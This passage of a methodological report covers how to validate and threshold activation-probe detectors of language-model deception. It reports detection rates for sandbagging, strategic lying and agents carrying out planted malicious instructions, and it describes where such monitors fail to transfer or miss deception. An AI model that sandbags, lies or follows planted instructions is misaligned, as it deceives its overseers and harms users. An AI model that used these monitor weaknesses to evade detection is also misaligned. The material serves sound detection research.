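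Researchers with very few examples sometimes hold out one at a time, which creates a different bias. For example, with 10 deceptive and 10 honest answers, a useless detector might score each held-out answer by the share of deceptive answers in the training data. Every deceptive answer would then score 9/19 and every honest one 10/19. Because every honest answer outscores every deceptive one, the AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that nesting does not remove this bias. Researchers can remove it by keeping the class shares the same in every training set.

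Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that researchers who only want to choose a classifier usually don't need nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation takes much less computation, and although it inflates scores, this doesn't affect the choice if it inflates all the candidates' scores equally. Publishing the inflated score would still overstate the chosen classifier's performance.

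### When the test comes from a different population

A detector often has to work on kinds of deception for which its builders could not collect examples. In the study of the five smaller models, probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from their own data sets, but averaged 0.468 over 30 tests on other data sets. Probes trained on role-playing ranked cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, backwards in all five models. The data sets also differed in format, which may explain part of the failure.

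Validation data from the familiar population can favour the wrong setting. Yen's probe had a held-out accuracy of 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28, but on a related task it had not been trained for, its AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs as high as 0.91, so the 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Machine-learning researchers call each such population a domain. The builders have labelled data from source domains and want the detector to work on a target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing settings for image classifiers. The last column gives the average accuracy on new domains under ordinary training.

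| Data used to choose | Assumption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from all the source domains, pooled | The target resembles the sources | 67.0% |
| Each source domain in turn, left out of training | The target differs from the sources as they differ from each other | 63.8% |
| Labelled examples from the target (the "oracle") | Such examples are available | 68.9% |

Leaving out whole domains did worse, even though it seems closer to testing on a new domain. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial data set in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. On the other six data sets, the gap is 0.8 points.

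#### A selection rule tested on new collections

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether combining the first two methods would work better than pooled validation alone. The candidates were 64 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for an image classifier. Zaveri developed the combined method on two image collections where he had measured all 64 candidates' performance on each target.

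The rule first keeps the 16 candidates with the best pooled validation scores. It then retrains each of them with one source domain left out at a time, scores it on that domain, and picks the candidate with the highest value of

average score − standard deviation across domains.

A candidate that scores 80, 80 and 80 gets 80. One that scores 95, 85 and 75 averages 85, but subtracting its standard deviation of 8.2 lowers its result to 76.8.

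Zaveri fixed this rule before training or testing on two more collections, and compared its choices with those of pooled validation. The differences are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Test collection | Average difference | Targets where the rule did better | Targets where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
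| SVIRO (car interiors) | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the study doesn't show that there is a benefit or that the two methods are equally good. One camera location gained 2.725 points, and without it the TerraIncognita average would be negative. One car model lost 4.272 points. The extra step required 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation.

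For all 14 targets, the rule's choice scored better across the source domains than pooled validation's choice, but it did better on the target in only five cases. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences among the sources may not resemble the difference between the sources and the target. Leaving out a domain also means training on less varied data than the final model will have, and a penalty for variation can be sensitive to noise.

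The results also suggested that the rule might do better if it re-ranked only the top eight candidates on pooled validation. It won five times and lost three when it chose one of those eight, but lost all six times when it chose one ranked 9th to 16th. When Zaveri tried the restricted rule on all four collections, however, it did worse than pooled validation by an average of 0.371 points, so he kept pooled validation.

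This evidence comes from image classifiers with one architecture and short training runs. An earlier experiment in the same paper used product reviews and a different rule, which gave half its weight to the worst source domain. That rule lowered accuracy by 0.344 points (interval −0.651 to −0.045).

#### Averaging over source domains

Li and colleagues used a simpler method to choose the layer for a detector of false answers. They treated each of six question-answering data sets in turn as the target. For each of the other five, they fitted a direction at every candidate layer on 70% of the questions and measured its AUROC on the remaining 30%. They chose the layer with the highest average AUROC over those five data sets and kept it fixed for all later experiments on that target.

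The average gives each source equal weight, so one large data set cannot dominate the choice. Unlike Zaveri's rule, it does not penalize uneven scores. The method tests each direction only on its own domain, so it is closer to pooled validation than to leaving domains out. A layer can score well if each source has its own useful direction there, even if no direction works for all of them. Li and colleagues did not compare this method with other ways of choosing the layer, so their results don't show which is best. Its clear advantage is that choosing the layer requires no target labels.

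### Tuning on the target is a different claim

Yoo and Skapars measured how much target labels can improve a probe. Their probe, trained on role-playing, had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they used labelled target examples to guide the choice of principal components, its AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. They scored each choice on target examples that had not guided it, so the gain comes from information about the target rather than from choosing and testing on the same data. Builders who had never seen the target would lack that information.

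They also tried choosing components without any target data, by having a language model judge which ones represented something general enough to transfer. This gave 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging, where three quarters of the gain depended on target labels.

A result tuned on the target shows what a detector can do when labelled examples of the new population are available, but not that it will work on a population its builders have never seen. Li and colleagues make this distinction clear by stating how many labelled target questions, such as 25 or 50, they used to combine their detectors. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several target domains at once, because tuning a method to all of them is harder than tuning it to one.

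Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results as oracle results, limit access to the target data and avoid comparing them with results from methods tuned without that data. If the builders of the invented detector used 50 labelled answers about insider trading to choose a layer, they would have to report using them, leave them out of the test and let any rival method use them too.

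## Choosing layer, rank and signature by a written rule

Even with good validation data, the builders of the invented detector have 48 scores and several reasonable rules for choosing among them. They could take the setting with the highest score, the simplest setting that comes close, or the earliest layer that does nearly as well. If they choose a rule after seeing the scores, they can pick whichever one gives the result they like, so they write the rule down before computing any validation score.

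### What the rule has to fix

The rule begins with a complete list of candidates. If the builders see that layers 16 and 20 did well and then add layer 18, they have made a choice that the rule did not cover. They can, however, shorten the list beforehand for reasons unrelated to the scores. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict, while a model is still working on a maths problem, whether its answer will be correct. Before fitting any probe, the researchers decided to read the activations after 128 tokens, because between 92.8% and 99.6% of the training and validation solutions were still unfinished at that point.

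Borrowing a layer from earlier work also shortens the list, but the builders need to check how the earlier researchers chose it. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because another study had found the highest cross-domain AUROC there. If that study's domains included any that Yoo and Skapars later tested on, the test data had already influenced the choice of layer.

AUROC is a convenient metric here because the builders have not set a threshold yet. Bajwa and Poesio preferred it to accuracy partly because their two kinds of probe produce scores on different scales, so no single threshold would suit both. For a detector that will run at a 1% false-positive rate, comparing true-positive rates at that threshold would depend heavily on a few unusual cases, because 1% of the 200 honest validation answers is only two.

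Some probes also vary with the random seed. Logistic regression gives essentially the same weights every time, so it needs only one fit per setting. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe, which learns how much each token should count, starts from random weights. They train three copies and average the scores the copies give each text, so their detector is all three copies together. Other researchers average the three AUROCs instead, which measures how well a single copy typically performs. The rule should specify one of these methods. Keeping the best of three copies at each of 48 settings instead would mean choosing among 144 candidates.

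If the researchers don't specify how to break ties, the software's default applies. The usual function for finding the largest number in a list returns the first one when several are tied. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied when a model watching a video should answer a question. For comparison, they used an ideal policy that knows when the evidence is on screen. Several moments were often equally good, and taking the earliest by default made the ideal policy look worse than it was, so they report its accuracy under several ways of breaking ties.

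Finally, the rule sets the minimum conditions a setting must meet to be eligible and specifies what happens if no setting meets them. Builders who don't decide this in advance will be tempted to relax the conditions once they see that every setting has failed.

### The rule for the 48 settings

The builders of the invented detector write the following rule.

1. The candidates are the 48 combinations of eight layers, three ranks and two signatures.
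2. The metric is AUROC on the 400 validation answers, with one fit per setting.
3. A setting is eligible if its AUROC is at least 0.75.
4. Any eligible setting within 0.005 of the highest score counts as tied with it.
5. Among tied settings, take the lowest rank, then the earliest layer, then the whole-answer average over the last token.
6. If no setting is eligible, report that and leave the test set unused.

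They then score the settings. The table gives the AUROCs for the whole-answer average. The best last-token setting scored 0.79.

| Layer | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.580 |
| 8 | 0.603 | 0.688 | 0.701 |
| 12 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| 16 | 0.702 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| 20 | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| 24 | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| 28 | 0.681 | 0.808 | 0.806 |
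| 32 | 0.665 | 0.797 | 0.793 |

The highest score is 0.843, at layer 16 and rank 16. Rank 4 at the same layer scores 0.841, a difference of 80 out of 40,000 pairs of answers. Only these two settings reach 0.838, the cutoff for a tie, so the builders choose rank 4, the lower rank, and later test that setting.

The choice of layer depends on the tolerance of 0.005. The one-standard-error rule, a common convention in statistics, takes the simplest candidate within one standard error of the best. The standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.022, so this rule would lower the cutoff to 0.821, and the same tie-breaks would lead to layer 12 at rank 4. That choice would also be defensible, but builders who had seen the table could justify layer 12 or layer 16 by adjusting the tolerance.

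### Three ways to choose a layer

Taking the layer with the highest validation score is the simplest method. It works well when one layer is clearly better than the others and the detector will be used on the same kind of text as the validation set. When several layers are nearly tied, a different sample of answers could easily change which one scores highest.

The problem is worst when the validation set is too easy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, using prompts that instructed the model to answer honestly or to lie. The best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in all four models. When scores are this close to perfect, a few pairs can decide which layer scores highest, so the best layer may be weak evidence of where the model represents deception.

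Another option is to take the earliest layer that reaches the maximum score. This settles ties, but the builders have to define "reaches". If they compare scores at full precision, exact ties are rare unless the scores are perfect, so this rule usually picks the same layer as taking the highest score. If they round to two decimals, two layers can differ by almost 0.01 and still count as equal. In the example, rounding doesn't change which layer is chosen, because only layer 16 scores 0.84.

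The Earliest Informative Layer criterion selects an earlier layer even if its score is slightly lower. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for probes that have to work where nobody can check the answers. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, a model might accept a sum as correct for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested whether the probes still detected the truth on Bob's.

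A layer l counts as informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5),

where both AUROCs come from validation data of the same kind as the training data, and AUROC_max is the highest at any layer. Subtracting 0.5 removes the part of the score that a guess would earn, so an informative layer has at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. The criterion selects the earliest such layer. If none is informative, it falls back on the middle layer of the model. This can happen only if every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer always qualifies.

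At rank 4 in the table above, the highest AUROC is 0.841, so the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.341, or 0.824. Layer 12 is the first to reach it, with 0.829. Raising the required share from 95% to 99% would move the cutoff to 0.838 and the choice to layer 16, so the written rule should also state the share.

An earlier layer is preferred because its probes are more likely to generalize. Mallen and colleagues found that early layers carried little signal, that probes in the middle layers tended to work on both Alice's and Bob's prompts, and that later layers were less predictable. This would make sense if later layers increasingly represent what the model is about to output, which differs from the truth whenever Bob is present. With the layer chosen by the criterion, their best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions, after training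 only on Alice's easy ones.

However, that result reflects both the probe and the layer criterion. Mallen and colleagues also proposed the criterion after seeing the pattern across layers in their transfer experiments, so a later study that adopts it unchanged would be a more independent test. The criterion can also fail, as it would have in Yen's study, where the held-out accuracies would have led it to choose layer 20 or earlier, although layer 28 transferred far better.

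### Excluding layers that reveal the answer

A layer can score high for the wrong reason. Ben-Ami and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a video model had been shown the evidence needed to answer a question, which they call readiness. They chose the layer by nested cross-validation when measuring how well the probes worked. They then altered the activations to see whether this changed the model's behaviour, and restricted the eligible layers for that experiment.

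The model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, and in its late layers a probe could identify that letter with an AUROC above 0.99. Altering the activations there might simply have replaced one letter with another, which would have shown nothing about readiness. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore excluded every layer where the letter was readable. This ruled out the layers with the highest readiness scores, because wherever the readiness probe scored above about 0.72, the AUROC for the letter was at least 0.90. They used a layer near the middle of the model instead.

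They also required the chosen probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 when the prompt let the model reply that it had too little evidence. If a model or data set fell short, they left that case out of the results rather than lower the minimum or look for another layer. The 0.72 and 0.80 figures presumably come from different data, since no layer could satisfy both conditions on the same videos.

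With the layer fixed, they added the readiness pattern to the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model switched from declining to answering in 101 cases, compared with three for a control change of the same size. They kept the same layer and analysis for a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, which switched in 91 cases, compared with seven for the control.

Keeping the minimum fixed prevents researchers from lowering it until a favoured case passes. The results then describe only the cases that passed, so readers need to know how many failed. If only two of ten models had qualified, for example, the results would be weak evidence about video models in general.

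A deception detector may need a similar condition even though it does not alter the activations. If most of the deceptive answers in the training data were option B, a late-layer probe could score well by detecting the letter. The builders could exclude layers where this is possible, or shuffle the options so that the letter no longer predicts the label. Ben-Ami and colleagues found that shuffling removed the problem in their data and strengthened the effect at the middle layer.

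### What a higher rank buys

A higher rank gives the probe more directions to combine. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* measured the benefit by training linear probes on between 1 and 50 principal components. PCA ordered the components by the variance of the activations, or of the differences between paired activations, in the study's own honest and deceptive answers. The study used no data from the new domains to choose the components. The columns give the AUROC for each Gemma 3 model, labelled by its size in billions of parameters.

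| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five components. The paper treats the poor results at rank 1 as evidence that deception does not lie along a single direction. This is weak evidence because a linear probe produces a single direction at any rank, and even with 50 components it combines them into one weighted sum. The first row shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor detector. The paper's better evidence is that probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another.

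A candidate list containing only rank 1 could miss a signal that is easy to find at rank 5. The number of components that is enough in one model may not be enough in another, so the builders should choose it on validation data. For probes of whether an answer is correct, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) sets the number of components and the strength of regularisation by cross-validation, keeping all answers to a question together and using only training and validation questions.

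### What a higher rank risks

Extra dimensions can also capture patterns that do not carry over to new data. *HalluWord* (2026) tested probes that detect which words a vision-language model has invented. It trained each probe on the activations of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and fitted the PCA on the same training data. It then converted the activations of five other models into a form the probe could take as input. The scores are F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the invented words and raises few false alarms.

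| Components | Source model | Average of five other models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.06% | 48.69% |
| 128 | 68.02% | 49.37% |
| 256 | 67.73% | 49.12% |
| 512 | 68.30% | 47.04% |

Choosing the rank by the source model's score would select 512, the worst rank for the other models. All five scored lower at 512 than at 256, although one of them accounts for nearly half of the drop. The experiment used a single random seed, so the differences among 64, 128 and 256 mean little.

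A suitable rank does not make up for narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on plainly worded answers did badly on eight other styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm. The average AUROC across those styles was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. When the training data included four of the styles, the averages on the other four were 0.979 and 0.983.

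### Choosing components individually

So far, a rank of r has meant the r components with the greatest variation. Yoo and Skapars instead chose components one at a time, using labelled target data. At each step they tried each of the top 100 and added the one that most improved the AUROC on target examples, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe's weights still came from the source data. A search that ends with 14 components has compared about 1,400 probes, so it matters that they scored the result on other target examples.

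They also looked for ways to choose components in advance. The components with the largest weights in a source-trained probe did no better on the new data than the full activations. Ranking components by their weights in a target-trained probe requires target labels, and on sandbagging it produced a detector that scored below chance.

The language-model judge partly worked. It received descriptions of each component, based on the eight source examples at each extreme, and rated from 1 to 10 how well the difference between the extremes would generalize. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. Other builders could include this step in their written rule because it needs only source data. They would have to write that they will keep the components with the highest rating, rather than name a cutoff of 6, because Yoo and Skapars could set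 that cutoff only after seeing the ratings.

### The training prompts as part of the signature

The signature can matter more than the layer or the rank. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies deception probes trained on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same true statement, but one follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers train the probe to tell the two cases apart, then apply it to ordinary answers. The wording of the instructions affects which direction the probe learns, so that wording is part of the signature.

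Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, training facts and choices of tokens. They used analysis of variance to divide the variation in the probes' scores among these factors, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
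| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On this evidence, they fixed the layer at 20 and concentrated on the prompts. That was reasonable for their study, but these shares depend on the range of options compared, so the 2.7% does not mean that layers hardly matter. The Gemma analysis covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, while they wrote 57 new pairs of prompts. In the invented detector's table, layers 16, 20 and 24 differ by at most 0.024 at rank 4, whereas layers 4 and 16 differ by 0.269. An analysis of only layers 16, 20 and 24 would give the layer a small share of the variation, and adding layer 4 would make that share much larger.

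It is also unclear which data the analysis used. The text describes validation data, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three data sets, but the caption of the main chart refers to the evaluation data sets. If the caption is right, the test data influenced the decision to fix the layer.

Natarajan and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing a prompt. The single prompt pair that did best on the validation answers raised the average AUROC over ten data sets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each data set from the evaluation results themselves raised it to 0.797, which they present as a ceiling. Some of that gain must be selection luck, but some is probably real. On one data set about lying under pressure, the standard prompts scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while prompts about that kind of dishonesty scored 0.697.

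### Which tokens to average

The choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variation in those 2,000 probes, but it can reverse a conclusion in another setting. In the study of five smaller models, role-playing probes ranked sandbagging backwards, possibly because the answers differed in format. The role-playing answers were free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers were structured replies to multiple-choice questions, and an average over the whole answer might pick up that difference.

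In a follow-up, the researcher replaced each sandbagging answer with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected option. Early tests on two models suggested that the effect depended on which tokens the probe averaged. The researcher applied a selection rule to one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and chose the final four tokens. The researcher then froze the protocol, including the comparison to report, and ran it with 912 answers on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been used to choose the tokens.

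| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised the AUROC under one signature and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that the code had formatted some training answers incorrectly. Correcting this reduced the difference only to 0.395, and the researcher reported the corrected result separately from the frozen one.

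The researcher fixed the four-token window before testing the second model, so that model's results could not have influenced the choice. The test was not completely fresh, because the original study had included the model and the answers came from the same data sets. The result also does not show that format caused the original failure, since the fixed sentence removed the reasoning in each answer as well. None of the four scores would make a useful detector. The experiment does show that naming the layer is not enough to describe a probe, and that the rule must also specify the tokens used in both training and testing.

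### Joint and one-at-a-time selection

The builders score all 48 combinations, which is called joint selection. Choosing the layer first, then the rank at that layer, then the signature takes less computation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of the part of a model's activations that represents the language of a text, takes this stepwise approach, comparing layers at rank 10 and then ranks from 1 to 100 at one layer per model. Bajwa and Poesio choose one detection layer for each behaviour and fit all five of their probes there, which disadvantages any probe that would work best at another layer.

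One-at-a-time selection can miss the best combination when the choices interact. Suppose the builders start with the last token at rank 1, where layer 24 scores highest. At that layer, the last token does best at rank 16, with an AUROC of 0.79. Switching to the whole-answer average raises the AUROC to 0.819, and the search ends after 11 settings. The builders never try the average at layer 16, which scores 0.843. A second pass through the layers would find it, and a different starting point might have found it on the first pass. A one-at-a-time rule therefore has to specify the starting setting, the order of the choices and the number of passes.

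Trying fewer settings also reduces the chance of picking one that scored well by luck, but this advantage is small because that luck doesn't carry over to the reported result on the separate test set. For simple probes on stored activations, joint selection over a few dozen settings takes little compute and is usually the better choice. One-at-a-time selection makes more sense when each setting needs a long training run or when there are thousands of combinations.

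### When the simpler setting should win

If two settings perform almost equally well, it makes sense to choose the simpler one, which may need less computation or be less likely to fit quirks of the training data. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that probes on 100 principal components performed almost as well as probes on the full activations while using less memory and computation, and that adding components brought no meaningful gain.

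However, the rule needs to define "nearly tied" with a number. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes its results as stable because the best accuracy for each task stayed within 5 percentage points as the number of components went from 4 to 64. This may be enough to show that the study's conclusions do not depend on its default of 16 components. But a 5-point margin is too wide for choosing a detector, since losing that much accuracy could matter more than using fewer components.

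The builders can base their tolerance on the standard error of the difference between two settings. At a correlation of 0.90, this is about 0.010, so they have almost no reason to prefer rank 16 over rank 4 for a gain of 0.002. They deliberately set the tolerance at 0.005, less than one standard error, to limit how much validation performance they can give up for simplicity. Rank 1 at layer 16 is simpler still, but it scores 0.139 below rank 4, far outside the tolerance.

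The builders also need to define "simpler". A probe at rank 4 has fewer weights to fit than one at rank 16, but a probe at layer 12 is no simpler than one at layer 16. Preferring the earlier layer therefore needs a separate justification, such as Mallen and colleagues' evidence about generalization. If the builders expected the detector to encounter new kinds of deception and found that evidence convincing, they could put the Earliest Informative Layer criterion in their rule and accept layer 12, but they would have to do so before seeing that layer 12 scores 0.012 lower on the validation set.

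## Setting the threshold and checking that it holds

The builders of the invented detector have chosen layer 16, rank 4 and the whole-answer average. They have left the alarm threshold until last because each combination of those choices produces scores on its own scale.

They set the threshold on the 300 honest calibration answers, so the luck that helped the chosen setting win on the validation answers cannot affect the threshold. If they finish the detector before scoring the calibration answers, they can also guarantee a limit on false alarms.

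### Why a best-fitting cut-off looks too good

Many studies pick the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the data they report. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the deceptive answers scored 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3, and the honest ones scored 8, 5, 2, 1 and 0. A threshold of 2.5 classifies eight of the ten correctly, the most any threshold can. This is partly because two deceptive answers happened to score 3 and 4 while no honest answer did. The scores in another sample would be distributed differently, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of accuracy on new answers.

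Medical researchers have measured this bias, because many diagnostic tests produce a number that doctors have to turn into a yes or no. Leeflang and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, simulated picking the best cut-off and measuring accuracy on the same patients. Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. When both were truly 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies with 40 patients and about 86% in studies with 200.

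*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) found a similar bias with real patients. Choosing the cut-off separately in each sample of 100 people overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, although the best one for the whole population was 8. With samples of 1,000, the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. With the predefined cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average estimates matched the population values.

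Authors who follow STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, define and justify their cut-offs and distinguish those they specified in advance from exploratory ones. Likewise, if the builders notice after the test that a lower threshold would have caught more lies, they can report that as exploratory, but the results at the recorded threshold remain the primary ones.

### A limit that holds with 95% confidence

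Suppose the builders want to flag at most 5% of honest answers. With 300 honest answers for calibration, they could set the threshold at the 15th-highest score, since 15 is 5% of 300. Over many calibration sets, the true false-positive rate would average just under 5%. In any one study, however, it would have a 46% chance of exceeding 5%, because 300 answers are only a sample.

Gao uses an older statistical rule that allows for this. Let α be the limit and t the score that a share α of all honest answers exceed. Any threshold below t breaks the limit. If the builders use the r-th highest of m calibration scores, their threshold falls below t only when fewer than r of those scores exceed t. Each score exceeds t with probability α, so

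Pr(true rate > α) = Pr(X ≤ r − 1),

where X is the number of successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability α. The builders take the largest r for which this probability is at most 5%.

The strictest threshold the calibration data can supply is the highest score, r = 1. It breaks the limit only if none of the m scores exceeds t, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this at or below 5%, the builders need

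m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% limit, 58 answers are just too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. With 59, the probability drops to 0.048.

| Limit on false positives | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than this, no calibration score can serve as a threshold with 95% confidence. The builders then have to collect more data, accept a looser limit or report that they could not set a threshold.

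With 300 honest answers, the rule sets the threshold for a 5% limit at the ninth highest score. A 1% limit is only just possible, and its threshold is the highest score.

| Limit | Threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds the limit | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15th highest | 46% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 10th highest | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 9th highest | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2nd highest | 20% | 0.7% |
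| 1% | Highest | 4.9% | 0.3% |

This caution means the detector misses more deceptive answers. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width and the true AUROC is 0.81, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate catches about 34% of deceptive answers. At 3% it catches about 26%, and at 0.3% about 7%. A larger calibration set reduces this loss. With 3,000 honest answers, the builders could put the threshold at about the 130th highest score, and the true false-positive rate would average a little over 4%.

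#### What the guarantee assumes

The formula requires the calibration scores to be independent. If the 300 answers were five answers to each of 60 prompts, the builders could keep one random answer per prompt. That would leave 60 scores, which is too few for a 1% limit. A 5% limit requires at least 59, so the threshold would be the highest of the 60.

The guarantee holds when the detector raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. Gao's original code also raised an alarm when a score equalled the threshold. He corrected this after the test and disclosed the change, which didn't affect any decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

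Finally, new harmless cases must come from the same population as the calibration cases. The builders can check this on the test set. With the threshold at the ninth highest of 300 scores, they should expect about six false alarms among the 200 honest test answers. Eleven would be a rate of 5.5%, above the limit, but eleven or more would occur nearly 10% of the time even if the populations matched. Thirteen or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would be a reason to suspect that the populations differ. Whatever the count, the builders report it and leave the threshold unchanged.

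### Several chances to raise an alarm

A 5% limit per answer does not limit false alarms to 5% of conversations. If a harmless conversation contains n answers, and each independently has probability p of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each answer has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm in a conversation is 23% with five answers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Without independence, the chance with ten answers could be anywhere from 5%, if they all raise alarms in the same conversations, to 50%, if no two ever do. The builders therefore can't work out the rate per conversation from the rate per answer alone, however many answers they collect.

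The builders must first decide what an alarm interrupts, such as an answer, a conversation or a whole task. If an alarm interrupts a conversation, they should take the highest score in each harmless conversation and apply the formula to those scores. A conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the guarantee covers conversations. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 59 harmless conversations, however many answers each contains.

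### Four tests with locked thresholds

In October 2026, Gao applied this method to four detection tasks. For each task, he used harmless calibration cases to set thresholds for 5% and 10% limits, and locked them before using the test data. He had also decided that a useful detector should catch at least 80% of its targets under each limit.

| What the detector predicts | One case | Harmless calibration cases | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
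|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation has high stakes | One input | 69 | Highest | 3rd highest |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |
| Whether an agent will follow planted instructions | Ten attempts at one task | 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
| Whether a browser agent will fail | One task template | 23 | None | None |

The high-stakes and refusal tests used data sets whose earlier results Gao had seen, so he calls these tests retrospective. He planned the two agent tests in advance.

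#### High-stakes conversations and refusals

For each task, Gao compared a detector that uses activations, one that uses the visible text, and a combination of the two. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes conversations, but it caught only 64% of them under the 5% false-alarm limit and 74% under the 10% limit. For refusals, its AUROC was 0.935, and it caught 72% and 78% under the same limits. False alarms stayed within the limits on both tasks, but the combined detector did not reach the required 80% on either task.

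Under the 5% limit, adding the activations to the text-based detector still raised the share of high-stakes conversations it caught by 26 percentage points and the share of refusals by 11 points. Some of the refusal requests had also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that had not, the combined detector caught 71% and 77%, and the gain under the 5% limit was still 8 points.

An exploratory experiment on refusals showed that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a threshold. Gao trained a detector to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught under the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. The experiment doesn't establish a better way to train detectors, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at the 5% limit caught fewer refusals, with the share falling from 72% to 57%.

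#### An agent that reads malicious instructions

In the third test, the agent attempted each task ten times. An attempt was unsafe if the agent carried out the planted instructions. A case counted towards the false-positive rate if at least one attempt was safe, and towards the true-positive rate if at least one was unsafe. Of the 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt and 38 had an unsafe one, so 31 counted towards both.

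| Detector | False alarms, 5% limit (of 75) | Caught, 5% limit (of 38) | False alarms, 10% limit (of 75) | Caught, 10% limit (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 2 | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| Last-token activations (primary) | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Averaged activations (secondary) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the limit set at 10%, the first three detectors had false-positive rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. These rates are hard to attribute to chance. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, a threshold at the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores would have produced about four false alarms in the 75 test cases, and 14 or more only 0.17% of the time. The text-based detector also exceeded the limit, so the failure was not specific to detectors that use activations.

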